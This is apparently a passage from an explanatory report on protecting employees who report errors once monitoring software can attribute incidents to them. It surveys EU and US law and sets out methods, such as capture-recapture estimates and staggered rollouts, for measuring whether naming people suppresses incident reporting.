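A rule that gives credit only for reports made before detection would be almost useless with a tool as fast as the retailer's. A fixed period that starts when the person becomes aware of the event would work better. The EU aviation regulation sets a 72-hour deadline for compulsory reports, which gives someone time to finish a shift, sleep and talk to a colleague or union representative.

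If reporting earns credit, a reckless employee might file a report after each offence to escape discipline, so aviation schemes exclude gross negligence and deliberate violations. Credit could also feel unfair to harmed customers or patients, since the person responsible would face a lighter penalty for reporting the harm. Giving late reports equal credit, as the pilots' template agreement does, weakens the reason to report early. A pilot's extra training or an engineer's help with repairs needn't depend on credit, because neither is a penalty.

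### Who writes the rules

Staff are more likely to believe a promise that they can enforce. Under the UPS agreement, the company must give the union written details of a significant technological change at least 45 days before a joint meeting on its effects, and must normally hold the meeting before it introduces the change. Unresolved questions go to a committee with equal numbers of company and union members. UPS also acknowledges in the agreement that there have been problems with its use of technology. If the union alleges misuse, a senior representative of the company must meet with one from the union.

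The EU aviation regulation requires every organisation it covers to consult staff representatives before adopting its internal just-culture rules. Consultation is weaker than a right to bargain because the employer can still do as it planned. But consultation takes less time and also reaches workplaces where the union is too weak to win a contract like the one at UPS.

Negotiation takes months, during which a useful safety device may go unused. Agreements also expire, and the next one may be worse. Negotiators may care most about dismissal, while a new employee may care more about whether her colleagues can see her mistakes. A company without a union could ask staff to vote on the rules, but the company could usually change them later, as the Florida city did when it made its cameras permanent.

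### European law in December 2026

Of the main EU laws in this area, only the aviation regulation is designed to protect safety reports. It bars employers from penalising staff on the basis of information that a reporter supplied, and bars disciplinary and administrative authorities from using the report against the reporter or anyone mentioned in it. These protections don't apply to wilful misconduct or to a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk. Employees can complain about breaches to a national body. The United Kingdom has kept a similar article, *Protection of the information source*, and made its Civil Aviation Authority responsible for it. The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and found that reports had increased and improved, but that the just-culture provisions were difficult to put into practice. The regulation made many reports compulsory,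 so the increase can't be credited to the protections alone.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every workplace. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

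In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber EUR 824,990,000 under this article and Article 13, which covers what people must be told (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber's software could suspend drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

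Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if software alone makes the decision, so an employer can try to avoid it by having a manager approve each decision, but a token approval shouldn't be enough. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An attribution tool's finding might also count as one if managers nearly always follow it, though that ruling concerned loans.

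The AI Act will add duties for employers from 2 December 2027. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. Many attribution tools would qualify. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee such a system and tell workers and their representatives before using it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union delayed them in an amending regulation adopted in July 2026. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment.

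Systems already in use by then will be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that installs cameras in its vans in 2027 could therefore run them for years without meeting the new rules. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

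The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's transparency duties as the EU's first for algorithms. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and judge them, and only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can contest a significant decision and ask for a human to review it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must also answer a request for review in writing within two weeks and correct any decision that infringed the worker's rights.

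Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and all but four missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The four appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. Simet and Bacciarelli, who argue for faster action, wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Until a country passes its law, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Protection will also vary because the directive leaves much of the implementation to member states, as *A window of opportunity at risk* explains in relation to Germany. The directive doesn't cover Hanna or Tomas, who have ordinary jobs.

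### American law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Section 1904.35 of the federal workplace-safety recordkeeping regulations forbids employers to dismiss or discriminate against an employee for reporting a work-related injury or illness. The Occupational Safety and Health Act also prohibits retaliation against people who exercise their rights under it, such as by complaining about a hazard, but they have only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint with the government. The UPS agreement also protects drivers who report injuries, so they can use the grievance procedure as well to challenge retaliation.

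Federal officials accept that an employer may discipline an injured worker for breaking a safety rule if it gives the same discipline to workers who break the rule but don't report an injury. Data from monitoring software can help either side in such a case. Suppose a warehouse camera flags a worker for lifting a box incorrectly, and she reports a strained back. The employer can cite the flag as a reason for discipline unrelated to her report. But if the camera flagged 200 bad lifts that week and the employer punished only the two people who reported injuries, the same data would be strong evidence of retaliation. She would need access to the other 198 flags to show this.

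State laws mostly address discrimination or notice, and none of the measures described here gives credit to someone who reports a mistake. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in decisions such as discipline and dismissal, and has required them to tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7 in 2025, a more direct rule that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. From January 2027, California privacy rules will give people notice, information and a way to opt out or appeal when covered businesses let automated technology replace, or largely replace, human decisions about matters such as suspension and dismissal.

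### When the software got there first

Suppose a baggage handler at an EU airport scrapes an aircraft door with a loading vehicle, and a camera system flags the contact and identifies her from the roster. She must report it within 72 hours, because handlers have a duty to report. Her employer can't penalise her based on what she reports, such as that she misjudged the distance because a floodlight was out. But the regulation doesn't stop the employer from acting on the video.

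The regulation also generally bars the state from bringing proceedings over unintentional violations it learns of "only because they have been reported". This protection does not apply if the aviation authority already knew about the scrape from another source. If only the airport's software had detected it, and the authority learned of it from her report, the protection should still apply, because what the airport knew is separate from what the state knew.

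Airline pilots have more protection than the handler because other European rules require flight data monitoring to be non-punitive, but most workers have less than the handler. The table below compares the position of workers who voluntarily explain an incident that software has already flagged.

| Rule | Does reporting after the flag protect the person? |
|---|---|
| EU aviation regulation | Partly. The employer can't use the report, but may use other evidence. |
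| Danish law for air traffic controllers | Yes, if the controller reports within 72 hours, subject to the exceptions. |
| American waiver for aviation violations | Generally yes, within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and involved no accident or crime. |
| GDPR Article 22 | No. It restricts solely automated decisions whether or not anyone reports. |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | No. It requires oversight and notice. |
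| Platform Work Directive, where in national law | No. A person must decide on suspension, and the worker can contest it. |
| US injury-reporting rule | Only against punishment for the report, and only for injuries and illnesses. |
| UPS agreement | No specific protection, and the report might corroborate the telematics. |
| New York City matrix | No, and the report might provide an independent basis for discipline. |

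Better detection weakens any protection that covers only the report. When few incidents left a trace, an employer that couldn't use a report often had no other evidence, but software that records most incidents can supply it. The Danish law avoids this problem by protecting the person from punishment for the event.

An employer outside aviation could write a similar rule without waiting for a legislature. The rule would promise not to discipline anyone for an honest error that the person explains within 72 hours of learning about it, whether a colleague, a customer or the software noticed it first. It would also bar managers from using the explanation to corroborate an automated record. The promise would not cover recklessness or deliberate harm, and someone other than the employee's manager would decide whether a case involved either. Under that rule, Hanna could describe how she misread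 the box, and the engineer who made the same mistake three weeks earlier could report it too.

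## How can an organisation measure whether reporting has changed?

An employer that promises not to punish honest errors, or starts naming people in its incident messages, can count reports to look for an effect on reporting. But a higher count can mean more openness instead of more errors, as Edmondson pointed out about the hospital wards she studied.

### What hospital report counts can show

English hospitals have the largest collection of incident reports for testing how to measure changes in reporting. Between January and March 2026, acute trusts, which run general hospitals, recorded between 9 and 124 incidents for every 1,000 days that patients spent in their beds. Differences in how dangerous the hospitals are are unlikely to explain a nearly fourteenfold gap. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) warns that a low rate may reflect under-recording and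 a high rate may reflect a more open culture.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found no significant link between a trust's reporting rate in 2011 and either its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were, or its patients' opinion of their care. Reporting was slightly higher where staff said the trust encouraged it (a correlation of 0.26) and slightly lower where they said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18, which accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in reporting rates between trusts). Reporting was not significantly linked to whether staff thought the trust treated people fairly. Howell and colleagues advised against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

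Kaya, Ustebay and colleagues (2023) later allowed for more complicated relationships in *Exploring the impact of safety culture on incident reporting*, which used five years of staff-survey answers and incident reports from 109 acute trusts. They sorted the yearly report totals into three equal groups (low, medium and high) and trained 14 machine-learning methods to predict a trust's group from 41 survey answers and the year. The best method was right 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent from guessing.

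Even this modest result may be too favourable. Large hospitals file more reports than small ones every year, and because the researchers split the yearly records at random, a method could be trained on a trust's 2018 figures and then tested on its 2019 ones. Its accuracy may therefore have come partly from identifying the hospital. The best method was right 54 per cent of the time for reports per 1,000 bed days, a measure that allows for size. Kaya and colleagues also used only questions that the survey asked in all five years, and none of the 41 answers they used was about fair treatment after an error.

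The answers that mattered most included how many staff had suffered harassment, bullying or abuse from colleagues. Trusts where more staff had suffered it were more likely to be in the high-reporting group, perhaps partly because staff reported the abuse itself as an incident. A high count can therefore reflect mistreatment of staff as well as openness. The analysis compares hospitals, so it can't show whether a hospital would receive more reports if its culture improved.

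### Better measures

An organisation with an attribution tool can do better, because the tool's sensor gives it a second list of incidents to compare with the reports. Six measures are more useful than a total:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detected events that staff also reported | Sensor events with a matching report ÷ all sensor events | False alarms, or an update that changes what the sensor detects |
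| Reports of events the sensor missed | Count the reports with no matching sensor event | Fewer such events may have happened |
| Near misses per harmful incident | Reported near misses ÷ reported incidents that caused harm | A change in how people grade harm |
| Time to report | Median time from incident to report | A quicker form, or a rush to report before the tool names someone |
| Share filed anonymously | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | A rise may come from frightened people who would otherwise have said nothing |
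| Fear of blame | The same survey questions, before and after | People may give the answer the employer wants |

When an organisation calculates the share of detected events that staff reported, it should leave out events it knows about only from staff. For example, American employers must tell the workplace-safety regulator when an employee is hospitalised because of work. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* found 2,887 such workers in Michigan between 2016 and 2018, of whom employers had reported 1,260 (44 per cent). Hospitals had separately reported 2,238 of these workers, and employers had reported only 611 of those (27 per cent). The first figure is higher because it includes cases that only employers reported, all of which count as reported, and leaves out cases that nobody reported.

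Someone also has to match each report to a sensor event by time, place and type, which could reveal who wrote a confidential report. A gatekeeper like the ones airlines use could do the matching and give managers only the totals.

A new reporting system can easily change near-miss ratios and reporting times by accident. Between 2021 and 2024 the English health service replaced its national reporting system. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares monthly averages under the two systems. Recorded no-harm incidents rose by 3 per cent and fatal ones by 128 per cent, from 558 a month to 1,273. The number of no-harm incidents for each harmful one fell from 2.4 to 1.8, which might look like a loss of openness about near misses. NHS England thought a real increase in harm was unlikely, and suggested that staff were unfamiliar with the new system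 or that nobody checked the harm grades before they were added to the data. The typical delay before an incident reached the national system fell from 18 to 32 days to zero, because hospitals no longer had to upload reports by hand. An organisation that changed its reporting form in the same month as it started naming people couldn't separate the two effects.

Surveys need to ask about blame directly. In the 2025 survey of NHS staff, 86 per cent said their organisation encouraged them to report errors, near misses and incidents, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026), a British charity. But 41 per cent did not say that it would treat them fairly if they were involved in one. A company that asked only about encouragement would miss most of the problem. AHRQ's *Hospital Survey Version 2.0*, a questionnaire from the US government's healthcare research agency, asks staff whether they feel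 their mistakes are "held against them", and whether, after a report, "it feels like the person is being written up, not the problem". It also asks how often staff report a mistake that someone caught before it reached the patient. Those answers are estimates, but they may cover events that no sensor recorded.

### An invented example

Suppose a warehouse company installs cameras that detect collisions and dropped loads. For six months the cameras count events but send no messages, and managers can't see who was involved. The company then starts naming the people involved. All the numbers are invented.

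| | Six silent months | Six months with naming |
|---|---|---|
| Events the sensor found | 200 | 200 |
| Incidents staff reported | 120 | 90 |
| Incidents on both lists | 60 | 70 |
| Share of the sensor's events that staff reported | 30% | 35% |
| Reports of events the sensor missed | 60 | 20 |
| All incidents the company knows about | 260 | 220 |

Reports of events the sensor missed fell from 60 to 20, while reporting of events it detected improved. This is the pattern to expect if tracing makes people report more of what the tool can detect and less of what it can't. A manager who looked only at the total would see a quarter fewer reports and might think the warehouse had become safer. Looking only at the events the sensor detected would also hide the fall.

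The company already knew about the ten extra visible events that staff reported, so it gained only explanations of them. If the events behind the 40 missing reports still happened, the company would not hear about them at all. But the fall could have an innocent cause, such as fewer of those events happening, so the company needs an estimate of how many incidents there really were.

### Estimating the incidents on neither list

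Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count fish in a pond. They catch 200 fish, mark them and put them back. If a later catch of 120 includes 60 marked fish, half the catch is marked, so the 200 marked fish are probably half of the pond, which must hold about 400. For the warehouse, the sensor's events are the marked fish and the staff reports are the second catch:

estimated incidents = sensor events × staff reports ÷ incidents on both lists = 200 × 120 ÷ 60 = 400.

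Researchers apply the same formula to injuries. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared two registers, which listed 70,063 and 44,075 injuries, with 31,189 in both. The simple formula gives an estimate of about 16,000 injuries in neither register. After adjustment for age, sex and country of birth, the estimate was 13,522. Under-reporting was 50 per cent higher among workers in precarious jobs, so the warehouse should also calculate its measures separately for agency staff, because an overall average could hide under-reporting among them.

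The formula works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that staff are as likely to report an event the sensor found as one it missed. Naming people breaks this condition because it gives them a reason to report the events the sensor found. In the second six months, there were still 400 incidents, and staff reported 35 per cent of the 200 the sensor found and 10 per cent of the 200 it missed. The formula gives 200 × 90 ÷ 70, or about 257 incidents, so the company could announce a 36 per cent fall that had not happened.

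Sources can also depend on each other in the opposite way. If workers saw no point in reporting what a camera had already recorded, they might report 40 of the detected events and 80 of the others, and the formula would give 600. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, describes both errors and cites the warning that nobody can test the assumption of independence directly. Even the silent baseline probably violates this assumption a little. A camera and a worker can both easily notice a pallet crashing to the floor, while a near miss in a dark aisle may escape both, so 400 is probably too low.

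Adding more sources, such as maintenance records or insurance claims, helps only partly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, because checking whether two sources depend on each other requires a third. But *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* tested five versions of the method on simulated data, and each was biased in at least one scenario.

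A random check is a better remedy. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes one for disease testing, where people who volunteer for a test are not typical. After voluntary testing closes, researchers test a small random sample of the whole population. Random selection keeps the sample from depending on who volunteered, and the timing keeps it from influencing anyone's decision to volunteer.

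The warehouse could choose a tenth of its shifts at random after the deadline for reporting incidents on them had passed. A gatekeeper would then interview the people on those shifts and examine the stock and equipment. If the gatekeeper found 40 incidents in the second six months, and staff had reported 9 of them, the estimated total would be 90 × 40 ÷ 9 = 400. The company would learn that incidents had not fallen and that staff now reported 22.5 per cent of them, down from 30. The check is imprecise, since 6 matches would have given 600 and 12 would have given 300. It also relies on people telling the gatekeeper what they did not report. If they hide the same near misses from the gatekeeper and the reporting system, the estimate will again be too low.

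### Introducing the tool one group of sites at a time

Measures from before and after naming still can't rule out other causes, such as a busy December or a new manager. The company can deal with many of these by starting at different sites at different times, in an order drawn by lot. Suppose it has 12 warehouses in three groups of four:

| Group | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
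|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silent | Naming | Naming | Naming |
| B | Silent | Silent | Naming | Naming |
| C | Silent | Silent | Silent | Naming |

In months 7 to 12, groups B and C show what would probably have happened in group A without naming. If reports of events the sensor missed fall by two-thirds in group A but hold steady in B and C, a busy season is unlikely to be the cause. Chance also becomes an unlikely cause if the same thing happens in group B once naming starts there.

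The sensor should run silently, but staff should know about it. Many employers must legally tell staff about monitoring, and workers who discovered hidden cameras would have good reason to distrust any later promise about blame. The company should therefore explain the cameras before the baseline begins. It should use the same reporting form and the same version of the detection software at every site until the comparison ends.

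The length of the baseline depends on how many reports come in. The Virginia Tech truck study recorded drivers silently for four weeks, but voluntary reports are usually much rarer than risky manoeuvres, so a baseline for reports probably needs to be longer. If reports arrive at random, a count that averages 60 will often be 8 higher or lower by chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of a third, the company needs a baseline long enough to collect about 120 reports of events the sensor missed, and an equally long period afterwards. About 50 reports are enough to detect a fall of a half. If each site produces five such reports a month, a group of four reaches 120 in six months, but a single site would need two years. These figures are minimums, because the comparison with the waiting sites adds more chance variation.

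The plan takes two years, and if the tool prevents injuries, group C will wait 18 months for the benefit. Workers in group B may also become cautious about reporting as soon as they hear what happened to a colleague in group A. Reports would then fall at the waiting sites too, and naming would look less harmful than it is.

### Results that should stop the rollout

The company should write down its stopping rules before it names anyone, since managers who have paid for a tool can usually find a reason to continue. No study has established the right thresholds, but these would be reasonable:

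- Over three months, reports of events the sensor missed are at least a third below what the waiting sites' figures would predict. If the waiting sites' reports fell by 10 per cent, a group that used to file 60 should have filed 54, so 36 or fewer would stop the rollout.
- The share of staff who say that mistakes are held against them rises by ten percentage points more than at the waiting sites.
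- A check of randomly chosen messages finds that more than one in ten named the wrong person.
- A manager punishes someone solely because of the tool's finding, or tries to find out who wrote a confidential report. One case is enough.

A rise in reports of visible events should not cancel any of these. The company should also avoid applying the first rule every month. If a group normally files 20 such reports a month, chance alone will produce a fall of a third or more in about 7 per cent of months, so at least one false alarm a year is more likely than not. For a three-month total, the chance of such a fall is well under 1 per cent.

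To stop, the company should return the cameras to silent mode and keep counting. If reports recover in group A while the other groups hold steady, the company has stronger evidence that naming caused the fall. If they don't recover, workers may not believe the cameras have stopped naming people, and the gatekeeper's interviews are the best place to ask them.
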